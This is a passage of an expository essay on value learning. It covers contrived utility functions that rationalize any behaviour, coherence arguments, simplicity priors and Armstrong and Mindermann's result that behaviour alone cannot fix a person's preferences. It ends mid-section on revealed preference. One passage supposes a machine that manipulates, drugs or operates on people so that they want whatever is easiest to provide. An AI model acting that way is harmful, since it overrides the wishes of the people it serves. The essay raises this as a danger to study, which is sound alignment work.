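# Simplicity priors and the utility functions that rationalize any behavior

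## Why any behavior maximizes some utility function

Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers commonly describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every way events might unfold. The agent pursues the goal by acting to make the expected number as high as possible. This approach works well for calculating the best behavior for a given goal, but it works poorly for inferring a goal from behavior. Every behavior, however pointless, is the best possible under some utility function, because there is always one that rewards doing exactly that.

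Such a function seems contrived, and the obvious remedy is to prefer simpler goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this remedy does not work. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, holds that it does work if we also measure how far the behavior outperforms random behavior.

### A machine with two levers

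A history is the record of an agent's actions and observations so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every history. The environment responds to the agent's actions with observations, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a utility function U assigns a number to a whole history. Adding up the rewards along a history gives one kind of utility function, but many utility functions are not sums of simple rewards.

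Suppose a machine has two levers, A and B, and the agent may pull twice. In the A-world, lever A pays a coin at every pull and lever B pays nothing. In the B-world, the payouts are reversed. The agent does not know which world it is in, so the calculation needs an environment prior ζ, which is a probability distribution over environments. Let ζ give the A-world a probability of 3/4 and the B-world 1/4, and let the utility U be the number of coins the agent receives.

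The expected utility of a policy is the average of U over the histories that the policy produces, with each world weighted by ζ. The policy "pull A, and switch to B if no coin comes" earns two coins in the A-world and one in the B-world, so its expected utility is 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.75. A policy specifies a lever for the first pull and a lever for each of the four possible records of that pull, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies, and none does better than this one.

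Some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always gains by waiting one more step, so every policy can be improved on. However, every policy is best for at least one utility function.

### The contrived utility function

Take any policy at all, for instance the poor one that always pulls B, and build a utility function out of it. Let U_π(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the action that π prescribes at that point, and U_π(h) = 0 otherwise. Then:

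- An agent that follows π produces only histories with U_π = 1, in every environment, so π has an expected utility of 1 under any prior ζ.
- No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can do better than π.

For the lever machine, with π = "always B", the two utility functions rank four of the policies as follows.

| Policy | Coins in the A-world | Coins in the B-world | Expected coins | Expected U_π |
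|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then switch if no coin comes | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B, then switch if no coin comes | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The contrived function ranks the worst coin collector of the four highest. A policy that differs from π only after an initial pull of A, which π never makes, also scores 1. But a policy scores less than 1 if it departs from π in any situation π can reach.

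The construction predates the dispute about simplicity. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses it constructively, to show that a reward function for well-behaved AI must exist. The function rewards the system every few steps if its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as its user intends. The paper then raises practical doubts about whether a learned model has the capacity to represent such a reward, and whether it could learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Since such a function trivially exists, the substantive question is how complicated it is.

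A common variant assigns a utility of 1 to each step where the action matches π, regardless of earlier steps. In worlds that can end, this variant can favor departing from π. Suppose π tells a robot to switch itself off at step 10, and the robot could otherwise run for 1,000 steps. The step-by-step version gives the robot 10 for obeying and up to 999 for skipping the switch once and following π at every other step. The whole-history version avoids this problem because a single departure from π forfeits all utility.

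An even simpler way to rationalize any behavior is to set the reward to zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans* points out. This is a persistent problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from observed behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the surplus of fitting reward functions "degeneracy" and proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed, with the all-zero reward as its example.

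The zero reward and U_π fail in different ways. Every policy is equally good under the zero reward, so it can't explain why the agent acted as it did. U_π favors the observed policy over the others, so requiring a goal to distinguish between policies rules out the zero reward but not U_π.

### The twitching robot

The contrived function became contentious in AI safety because of an argument from coherence about how very capable machines would behave. An agent that prefers one pizza to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the pizza it started with and less money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents a family of related results showing that an agent that avoids such self-defeating patterns will look as if it is maximizing expected utility. On this argument, a machine much smarter than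 its makers would show no self-defeating pattern that they could spot, so they should expect it to look like a maximizer, and maximizers with slightly wrong goals are dangerous.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last step. His central example is a robot that constantly twitches. The robot does not seem to be trying to achieve anything, yet it perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it in fact makes. His other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A" and an agent that follows a table of randomly generated actions, one for each history. None of them can lose money to a clever trader in any meaningful sense, since none has preferences to exploit. Shah concluded that calling an AI an expected utility maximizer is vacuous when behavior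 is the only evidence, and that an observer cannot infer from this description that the AI has goals.

The axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known result behind expected utility, mostly constrain choices between lotteries. An observer who watches a single history sees no lotteries and can always rank that history highest. Shah grants that the theorem can have more content when the outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function is defined over snapshots.

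Shah argues that intelligence alone does not rule out behavior like the twitching robot's. A system could in principle predict the world superbly and use none of its predictions when choosing its actions. He agrees that no one would build such a system, but that is a fact about builders and does not follow from the system's intelligence. He also rejects defining an agent's preferences by how it would choose between two histories if it had a long time to think, because the definition applies just as well to a thermostat or a rock.

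Shah allows one exception to his case against inferring goals. If a system contains an explicitly represented utility function, he expects goal-directed behavior most of the time, because a function that someone has written down must be relatively simple, and simple utility functions tend to produce behavior that looks goal-directed.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed an earlier step of the argument. People in the field often cite theorems as showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (strategies that some available alternative beats) unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley says no such theorem exists. If he is right, the coherence argument is weaker than Shah supposed, but Shah's point about the twitching robot still holds, because it needs only the construction of U_π.

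### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote the best-known defense of the link between coherence and goals, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts the construction and its consequence that no behavior is logically incompatible with utility maximization. She gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back, who has not been tricked if they wanted a few days in Paris. But she objects to focusing on logical possibility, because coherence can make some behaviors much more probable than others without ruling any out.

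Her other point is that coherence applies to behavior together with the internal process that produces it. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she names Alex, has actual preferences and beliefs. If those preferences do not favor this elaborate series of twitches, and Alex can notice and correct the mismatch, the twitching will change. This is true even though Alex could have had preferences that favored exactly these twitches.

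A more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. Some utility function makes this sequence optimal. But if the system's working parts favor both more gym access and more money, and weigh them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, there is still something to fix. Grace holds that the system itself, its makers, and competition from less wasteful systems would tend to fix it. She expects such repairs to leave the system close to where it started but less wasteful, which on average means more goal-directed, so a system that started out caring about money or clicks will rarely end up devoted to one exact sequence of twitches.

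She cautions that nobody knows how strong the forces are, and that humans have stayed incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. The coherence arguments also do not obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences inside it.

Grace seems right that a utility function can fit a system's behavior without describing what the system is aiming for. But she locates the difference in the system's internal machinery, so her reply is less help to an observer who can see only the policy. Her reply also depends on the judgment that a system is unlikely to end up with a utility function that prizes twitching. That judgment needs a measure of how improbable each utility function is, and the usual candidate is simplicity.

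### Measuring simplicity in bits

The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine (a general-purpose computer). *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string that consists of "01" repeated 32 times. It has 64 digits, but the phrase "32 repetitions of 01" fully describes it. A string of 64 coin flips will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than 64-digit strings. Fewer than one in 500 of these strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

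Policies work the same way. "Always pull B" is a very short program, whether the machine allows two pulls or two million. The random table, by contrast, needs one bit for each of about 366 billion possible histories if the machine allows 20 pulls, and if its entries are random, no program can shorten it appreciably. A contrived utility function U_π contains π, so specifying it takes about as many bits as specifying π.

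No algorithm computes K, and one can only approach it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. Variants that also count running time are computable. Levin's, for example, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

Another problem is that K depends on the choice of universal machine. For any given pair of machines, the dependence is limited. If 5,000 bits of code suffice to make machine 1 imitate machine 2, then no object's complexity on machine 1 exceeds its complexity on machine 2 by more than 5,000 bits. That difference is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but a change of machine could reverse the order of two rival goals of 300 and 340 bits. The size of this constant has no general upper limit, and as Armstrong and Mindermann remark, one could rig a language so that a favored answer has the one-character description "0".

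A 1964 idea of Ray Solomonoff's turns Kolmogorov complexity into a probability distribution. The Solomonoff prior, M(x), is the probability that a universal machine's output starts with x when its program is a sequence of fair coin flips. A program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so M(x) is the sum of these terms over all programs whose output starts with x. The shortest of these programs contributes 2^(−K(x)), so M(x) is at least that large, as Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In practice, M(x) is close to this bound.

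In the earlier example, a forecaster sees 32 repetitions of "01" and must predict the next digit. Suppose that "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits, and "repeat 01 thirty-two times, then print 1 forever" takes 35. Both programs fit the 64 digits perfectly, so only the prior separates them. It gives the shorter program 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so a forecaster who uses M will bet heavily on 0. Similarly, a simplicity prior over goals would give each utility function U a weight of 2^(−K(U)), which would favor the simpler functions among the many that fit the behavior.

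The same recipe gives a prior over environments if we weight every computable environment by its simplicity. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which the weighted average of these environments is itself treated as an environment. AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by Hutter, is the optimal policy in that mixture. The choice of universal machine matters more here than it does for prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that changing the machine changes the number of errors a predictor makes by at most a constant, but that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. An agent that acts on a bad prior may never make the observations that would correct it. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a standard measure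 of machine intelligence when the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's.

One of their examples, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) retells, is the "dogmatic prior". It puts nearly all its weight on worlds in which any departure from some arbitrary policy π brings zero reward forever after. As long as π does tolerably well in the real world, AIXI with this prior follows π and never finds out that a better policy was available. The contrivance is now in the beliefs instead of the utility function, so π is optimal under this prior even when the rewards are ordinary coins. Anyone who wants to infer goals from behavior must therefore fix the prior ζ beforehand, because being free to choose it restores the freedom that simplicity removes from the utility function.

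### What a good method should return

A method for ascribing goals has to give the right answer in some clear cases. In those cases, the right answer is the intended goal, the one that a competent observer, or the agent on reflection, would say the agent has.

A good method should choose the intended goal, whenever there is one, over contrived goals, even if the agent falls short of achieving it. For example, a player who always pulls A expects 1.5 coins but could have expected 1.75. Coin collecting therefore fits the player's behavior imperfectly, while the contrived function fits it perfectly. The method should still infer that the player's goal is to collect coins.

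A negated goal is the intended goal with its sign flipped, combined with the claim that the agent is systematically bad at getting what it wants. Under this explanation, a person who eats when hungry wants to starve and fails every time they eat. The method should reject this explanation, even though it predicts each meal as accurately as the ordinary one and takes only a few more bits to state.

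A rock never does anything, so it perfectly achieves the short goal "stay exactly as you are." The method should assign it no goal, or at most a negligible one. This requirement is more debatable than the others, since a thermostat is not so different from a rock and many people will readily say what a thermostat is for. But a method that rates a rock as highly competent at pursuing a goal fails to make the distinction that Shah's robot example showed was needed.

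With the environment prior held fixed, is a preference for simple goals enough to give these verdicts and rule out the contrived goals, or does the test need something else?

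## The argument that simplicity cannot pick out the true goal

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that simplicity is not enough to pick out the true goal. They consider a plan to build a machine that watches what a person does, works out what the person wants, and then pursues it more competently than the person can. Such a machine has to allow for human error, because people make mistakes constantly and systematically. If someone who wants to lose weight eats cake anyway, the machine should not serve them more cake. But to allow for error, the machine has to infer from the same behavior both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

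### Splitting behavior into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's wants with a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. They put everything else, including the person's skill, forgetfulness and biases, into a planner p, a function that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of planning would behave exactly as π prescribes. They state their results for policies that depend only on the current state, but a state can contain the whole history so far.

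Take the player from the lever machine who always pulls A. Here are some compatible pairs:

- The player wants coins, and the planner picks the lever that is likelier to pay at the start and never reconsiders.
- The player wants to pull A, and the planner is perfect.
- The player wants to avoid coins, and the planner gets everything backwards.

The paper's no-free-lunch result generalizes this. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, namely the one that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So even perfect knowledge of a person's policy can rule out only combinations of a planner and a reward function, not a reward function by itself.

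Some experiments seem to show otherwise. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman simulated agents that walk around a small grid of restaurants, and their method recovered both the agents' planning flaws and some of their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early draft of the paper, point out that the method had only six planners to choose from, none of which worked against the agent's own reward. The results depended heavily on this short list, which the experimenters chose. Even then, some findings took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or the agent is naive". An agent that values all the restaurants almost equally behaves much like one that chooses noisily, so the data could not separate the two.

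### Why more observation does not help

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best behavior unchanged. More data can resolve another ambiguity. If a player pulls lever A and gets coins, an observer can't tell whether the player likes coins or likes lever A, but can move the coins to lever B and see which lever the player pulls. With an optimal agent and enough environments, tests like this identify the reward function.

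The test fails when the agent may be irrational. Suppose the player follows the coins to lever B. A competent player who wants coins would do this, but so would a player who wants to avoid coins and always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. Each new environment lengthens the policy an explanation must reproduce, but the planner that ignores its input reproduces the longer policy just as easily. The theorem already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observations would add no information.

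In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent H that can press button B(0) or button B(1). H's complete algorithm is to start by pressing B(0), switch to the other button whenever an outsider presses a button X, and shut off after many turns. One observer could say that H wants whichever button X currently selects. Another could say that H wants B(0) and that X interferes with its judgment. A third could say that H wants B(1) and is mistaken until X corrects it. All three explanations predict every press correctly.

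### Counting the bits

A theorem that treats all planners alike proves little by itself, since most planners are absurd. The usual remedy is a simplicity prior, which here would give each compatible planner-reward pair a weight of 2^(−K(p,R)). Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this prior favors the contrived pairs instead of penalizing them.

The argument uses three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward function, all built from the policy π. Two of them use the greedy planner p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. R_π is the step-by-step counterpart of U_π. The negative of a planner, −p, treats every reward function as if its sign were flipped, so −p(R) = p(−R). Suppose the shortest program for π takes 1,000,000 bits. This figure and the others in the table are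 invented, but the small additions are of a plausible size.

| Pair | What it claims about the person | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant planner, zero reward | Wants nothing, and does what π prescribes anyway | 1,000,040 |
| Greedy planner p_g, reward R_π | Wants only to do what π prescribes, and does it | 1,000,100 |
| Negated planner −p_g, reward −R_π | Wants never to do what π prescribes, and fails every time | 1,000,110 |

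Each pair contains one copy of π plus a few short instructions, such as "return 0", "pick the action with the highest reward" or a minus sign, so its complexity is K(π) plus a constant. The greedy planner maximizes only the immediate reward, so it never departs from π to earn more later, as the robot with the off switch could.

No compatible pair can be much shorter than the degenerate ones. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to any compatible pair gives a program that outputs π, and no program for π is shorter than 1,000,000 bits. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, every compatible pair takes at least 999,980 bits, and the degenerate pairs are at most 130 bits above this minimum. If a sensible observer's account of the person takes 1,001,000 bits, the prior gives the constant planner 2^960 times as much weight as that account.

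The formal version of the argument has to exclude rigged programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, turning a policy into a constant planner, and flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward. Combinations of these operations convert any compatible pair into any of the degenerate ones. A language is "c-reasonable" if such a conversion adds at most c bits to a pair's description length. Two pairs have "comparable complexity" if their lengths differ by at most c bits.

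The proof takes the simplest compatible pair and converts it into a degenerate pair. The conversion adds at most c bits, so the degenerate pair lies within c bits of the minimum. The theorem would hold even if c were a billion, but we would then learn almost nothing from it. The paper requires only a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough". That seems acceptable here, because the operations are a few lines of code in any ordinary language, and a human policy is presumably enormous by comparison.

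### Other ways of charging for complexity

Description length ignores computing time, but penalizing computing time would not rule out all the degenerate pairs. To choose among 50 actions, the greedy planner with R_π has to run π 50 times. Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of the running time, so this fiftyfold slowdown adds less than 6 bits. A harsher measure adds the running time itself, but the constant planner with zero reward avoids the slowdown because it runs π once and never evaluates the reward.

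The greedy pair also avoids the problem if planners may read a reward function's source code. A planner can then check whether the code has the form "run π and compare", and if so run π directly. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, but the trick is simple enough to be convincing.

One could instead count only the reward function's complexity, but this favors the constant planner, whose reward function is zero. Counting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But a simple rule can divide the states into two groups, using the constant planner for one and the greedy planner with R_π for the other, and so split the complexity between planner and reward in whatever proportion is required. This doesn't prove that every measure of complexity fails, but it suggests that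 a patch aimed at the known degenerate pairs will allow new ones.

### What a reasonable account of a person costs

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a pair can be, but not that a reasonable pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgment about what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. They give no formal definition, and remark that having one would probably already solve the problem. Their argument that reasonable pairs are more complex is mostly qualitative, and they label its conclusion a conjecture.

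The argument starts from the claim that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an error known as anchoring. A reasonable pair has to imply not only that people anchor but also how strongly, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies between people. We judge such things easily, but they can still need a long description, just as social skills feel easy but are very hard to program.

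The draft made this precise with a bias function:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a)

This is how much immediate reward the person gives up in state s compared with the best action available. B is 0 everywhere for the constant planner with zero reward and for the greedy pair, and −1 everywhere for the negated greedy pair. For a reasonable pair, B varies from state to state in complicated ways, partly because of human error and partly because sensible people give up immediate rewards for later ones.

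The reasonable pair is enough to compute both π and the bias function B. So if B is complicated even to someone who already knows π, the pair must take more bits to describe than π does. The draft turned this into a theorem by assuming that describing π and B together takes over 5C bits more than describing π alone, where C is a constant that covers the small programming steps. If C is 200, B has to add more than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text.

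One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that this assumption was strong and unjustified, that the 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work, and that C could be large. The reviewer raised the score after the authors explained the assumption. The published version dropped the theorem and gave the qualitative argument instead. That seems more honest, since the assumption contained nearly everything in dispute.

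The published argument for the assumption is that a reasonable pair involves many contingent choices that π does not settle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behavior differently. In a study of the Allais paradox (two choices between gambles where many people's preferences conflict with expected utility theory), subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. So a judgment of someone's rationality depends on the judge's culture, personality and recent history as well as on the behavior.

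This evidence supports less than the paper's argument requires. It shows that there are many reasonable pairs, and picking out one particular pair from a million takes about 20 extra bits. But a simplicity prior favors the simplest pair rather than one specified in advance, and the simplest reasonable pair may need few of these choices.

Their last consideration is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior without finding one. The economists' best-known attempt, revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so it goes wrong when someone fails at something they were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann call the failure to find a simple method indicative but not a proof. It is fairly weak evidence, because a short program can be extremely hard to find.

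We learn more from a reasonable pair than from π alone, but none of these considerations rules out that the pair is also the shortest way to describe π. For example, "32 repetitions of 01" shows a repeating pattern that a list of the 64 digits leaves unstated, yet it is shorter than the list. If a person's behavior comes from something like a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for π might be the reasonable pair plus an instruction to run it. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair inside their copy of π, and would be slightly longer.

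This is quite likely for a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a short formula. It is much less likely for a human brain, which evolved without a clear division between wanting and planning, but the theorems can't settle that claim about brains. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without any experiments on people, and the complaint applies most strongly here.

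### The negated goal

Even if the conjecture is false and the reasonable pair is the simplest of all, a simplicity prior is still a poor way to distinguish that pair from its negation. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Flipping both signs is one of the basic operations, so in a c-reasonable language the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. This bound is proved for every compatible pair, including the ordinary account of the person who eats when hungry.

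If the minus signs add only 10 bits, the prior still favors the ordinary explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But another reasonable language could shrink or reverse that preference. For instance, a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest value makes the backwards greedy planner as short as the ordinary one. A preference that depends on the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding whether that person wants to eat or to starve.

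The negated goal also sets a minimum on a machine's worst-case regret. The regret of a policy, for a given reward function, is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward function. On the lever machine, the best policy earns 1.75 coins on average. The worst starts with B, switches levers only if B pays, and earns 0.25 on average. Suppose a machine takes over the levers for a player who wants either as many coins as possible or as few as possible, and the machine has no information about which. If its policy earns s coins on average, its regret is 1.75 − s if the player wants many coins and s − 0.25 if the player wants few. These add up to 1.5, so whatever the machine does, its regret is at least 0.75 in one of the two cases.

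The general theorem uses the same reasoning on the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

For any policy π a machine might follow, there is a reward function R for which its regret, Reg(π, R), is at least half the greatest regret possible for any policy and reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behavior, so watching the person doesn't lower this bound.

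The bound concerns the worst case and does not depend on how plausible each reward function is. If the machine had good reason to think the player almost certainly wants coins, it could collect coins and expect little regret. So the regret theorem matters only to the extent that neither simplicity nor anything else provides such a reason.

The result is also not original to the paper, since Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved it in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupted. The reviewer who objected to the 5C assumption pointed this out and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on simplicity. Their draft had its own proof, but the published paper credits the 2017 one.

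### Why this is worse than rival theories in physics

Scientists cope with many rival theories that fit the same data. In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why preferences are different. He invents a theory called Angel General Relativity, in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. Occam's razor makes this theory less probable than Einstein's from the start, and no observation can change their relative probability.

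In physics this hardly matters. An engineer who believes in the angels will calculate the same orbits and build the same satellites, so we can swap one theory for the other without loss. (One commenter noted an exception: someone who cares about the welfare of angels might act differently.)

Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict all the same behavior, if each is paired with a suitable theory of the person's irrationality. But a machine that acts on the person's behalf uses the preferences as its own goal, so it would act differently depending on which account it used. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps they want the coffee, or perhaps they would rather not depend on it but can't wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine would help them drink less. The same person doesn't take heroin. Most of us would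 call that a sound decision, but a machine could decide that it is a mistake, since the person would behave as if they wanted heroin after trying it.

The danger is greater if the machine can use manipulation, drugs or brain surgery to make someone vigorously pursue something new, a case Armstrong and Mindermann consider. One explanation of the change is that the person is rational throughout and wants different things after the treatment. Another is that the person's wants never changed and the machine has overridden them. Both fit the behavior before and after treatment. A machine that accepts the first explanation has a reason to make people want whatever is easiest to provide.

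Armstrong adds that the simplest account of human behavior treats people as always fully rational, so even drunken accidents count as intended. A simplicity prior would therefore favor an account we know is false. This claim goes further than the theorems, since it relies on the conjecture that a reasonable account is more complex. His main point doesn't need the conjecture, because even if simplicity slightly favored the right preferences, no later observation could correct a mistake.

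### Normative assumptions

Rohin Shah republished Armstrong's argument in a series on learning human values, introducing it as a reply to the idea that machine learning could learn people's biases and rewards together. He summarized the reply as "Not without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A normative assumption favors one planner-reward pair over another that produces the same policy, so it cannot be learned from observing behavior. They compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The easiest way to formalize such an assumption is to adjust the prior over pairs.

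The draft illustrates this with a spelling bee. A contestant who has to spell "normative" says "N, O, A", swears, calls themselves an idiot, turns red and looks at the floor. We all assume that they wanted to spell the word correctly, though their behavior is also consistent with wanting to misspell it and then look ashamed. We treat expressions of regret as evidence about what someone wants, but under the theorems they could be just more behavior to explain.

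People sometimes express regret they don't feel, and a machine that relies on regret alone might try to minimize it, perhaps by discouraging people from ever admitting to it. In *Normative assumptions*, a post on regret, Armstrong judges that the assumption "stated regret is often correct" helps somewhat when combined with a simplicity prior, but that using it fully would require a much better understanding of regret. One way to gain that understanding is to ask people whether the regret they expressed was genuine, and to assume that their answers are correct.

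A companion post, *Normative assumptions*, also uses other things people say about themselves as evidence, including how they describe their emotions and the stories they tell about their lives. Armstrong concedes there that different people and cultures would resolve the conflicts within this evidence in very different ways. The assumptions therefore reintroduce the contingent choices that made a reasonable account complex, though someone now makes those choices openly.

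*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists another candidate beside regret and emotion, which is the structure of the algorithm inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann explain it with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. That is the right choice if she wants money and expects to win, or if she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win big and expects to lose.

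One algorithm estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both call on this hand, but an observer who could read the algorithm would know whether Alice wanted to win or lose. This works only if the part labeled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain. In practice we would watch Alice play other hands, especially ones where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting her play would already require us to assume a great deal about how people work.

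Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this is cause for despair, because people regularly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. By the theorem, behavior and simplicity alone can't produce that agreement, so people must share some further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. They point to one early attempt, which starts with a roughly rational planner and lets it adapt to an agent's systematic errors. It is still unknown how small the set can be, or whether it should include a requirement that the behavior outperform random behavior.

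## Measuring how far a policy beats random policies on a goal

An agent that pursues a goal with any skill usually achieves more of it than an agent that acts at random. To use this as a test, we choose a baseline distribution ξ, which is a probability distribution over policies, and draw random policies from it. We then find the chance that a random policy does at least as well on the candidate goal as the policy π we are studying. Bits over random, B(π, U), put this chance on a logarithmic scale:

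B(π, U) = −log₂ Pr_{σ∼ξ}[ E_ζ(U | σ) ≥ E_ζ(U | π) ]

Here σ is a random policy, and E_ζ(U | σ) is its expected utility under the environment prior ζ. A score of 1 bit means that half of the random policies do at least as well as π. At 20 bits, only about one in a million does.

Suppose ξ picks a lever on the lever machine by a fair coin flip in every situation. All 32 policies are then equally likely, and the scores for coin collecting are as follows.

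| Policy | Expected coins | Policies that do at least as well | B in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then switch if no coin comes | 1.75 | 4 of 32 | 3.0 |
| Always A | 1.5 | 8 of 32 | 2.0 |
| B, then switch if no coin comes | 1.25 | 12 of 32 | 1.4 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 28 of 32 | 0.2 |

Four policies tie for first place because they differ only in what they would do if they pulled B first, and none of them does.

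If U is constant, as with the all-zero reward, every random policy ties with π, so the chance is 1 and B is 0. If only π satisfies the goal, the chance is ξ(π), the probability of drawing π, and B is −log₂ ξ(π). (Policies that differ from π only in situations π never reaches count as π here.) No goal can give π a higher score, because a random draw of π always ties with π. On the lever machine, the maximum score for π is 3 bits.

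### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) describes a similar quantity for outcomes instead of policies. Computing it requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. The quantity is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached. For instance, reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good.

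Yudkowsky interprets the number as a measure of how surprised we would be by the outcome if we believed no optimizer was at work. A highly optimized outcome is therefore strong evidence that there is an optimizer. He also extends the idea to plans, by measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is relative to all possible plans. Replacing "plan" with "policy" gives B. Kosoy calls the same formula the "g-factor" in her talk on an alignment proposal, which the post *PreDCA* summarizes.

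Counting policies instead of outcomes can change how much optimization power we measure. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several such measures, imagined two buttons, one that creates the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If we count outcomes, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimization power, although the two are equally easy to press. If we count policies, and the baseline presses each button half the time, pressing the first scores 1 bit and pressing the second scores 0. That seems a fairer account of what the agent did.

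Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky, said that his measure invites the same mistake as p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see an outcome worth 10 bits. A random process would do this well only once in 1,024 tries, yet the outcome is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done better.

The objection applies to B too. A high B is good evidence that the policy did not come from the baseline, but it doesn't measure how probable the policy would be if the agent had the goal. To calculate that, we would also need a model of how agents with the goal behave, including the errors they make.

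### Random shoppers

Economists faced a version of this problem when they tested whether people's purchases fit any utility function. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. The standard test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), checks that these preferences never form a contradictory cycle. A shopper who passes behaves as if maximizing some utility function. This function ranks baskets, not whole histories, so it can't reward each purchase just for being the one the shopper made. Economists also assume that shoppers always want more of something, which rules out a constant function.

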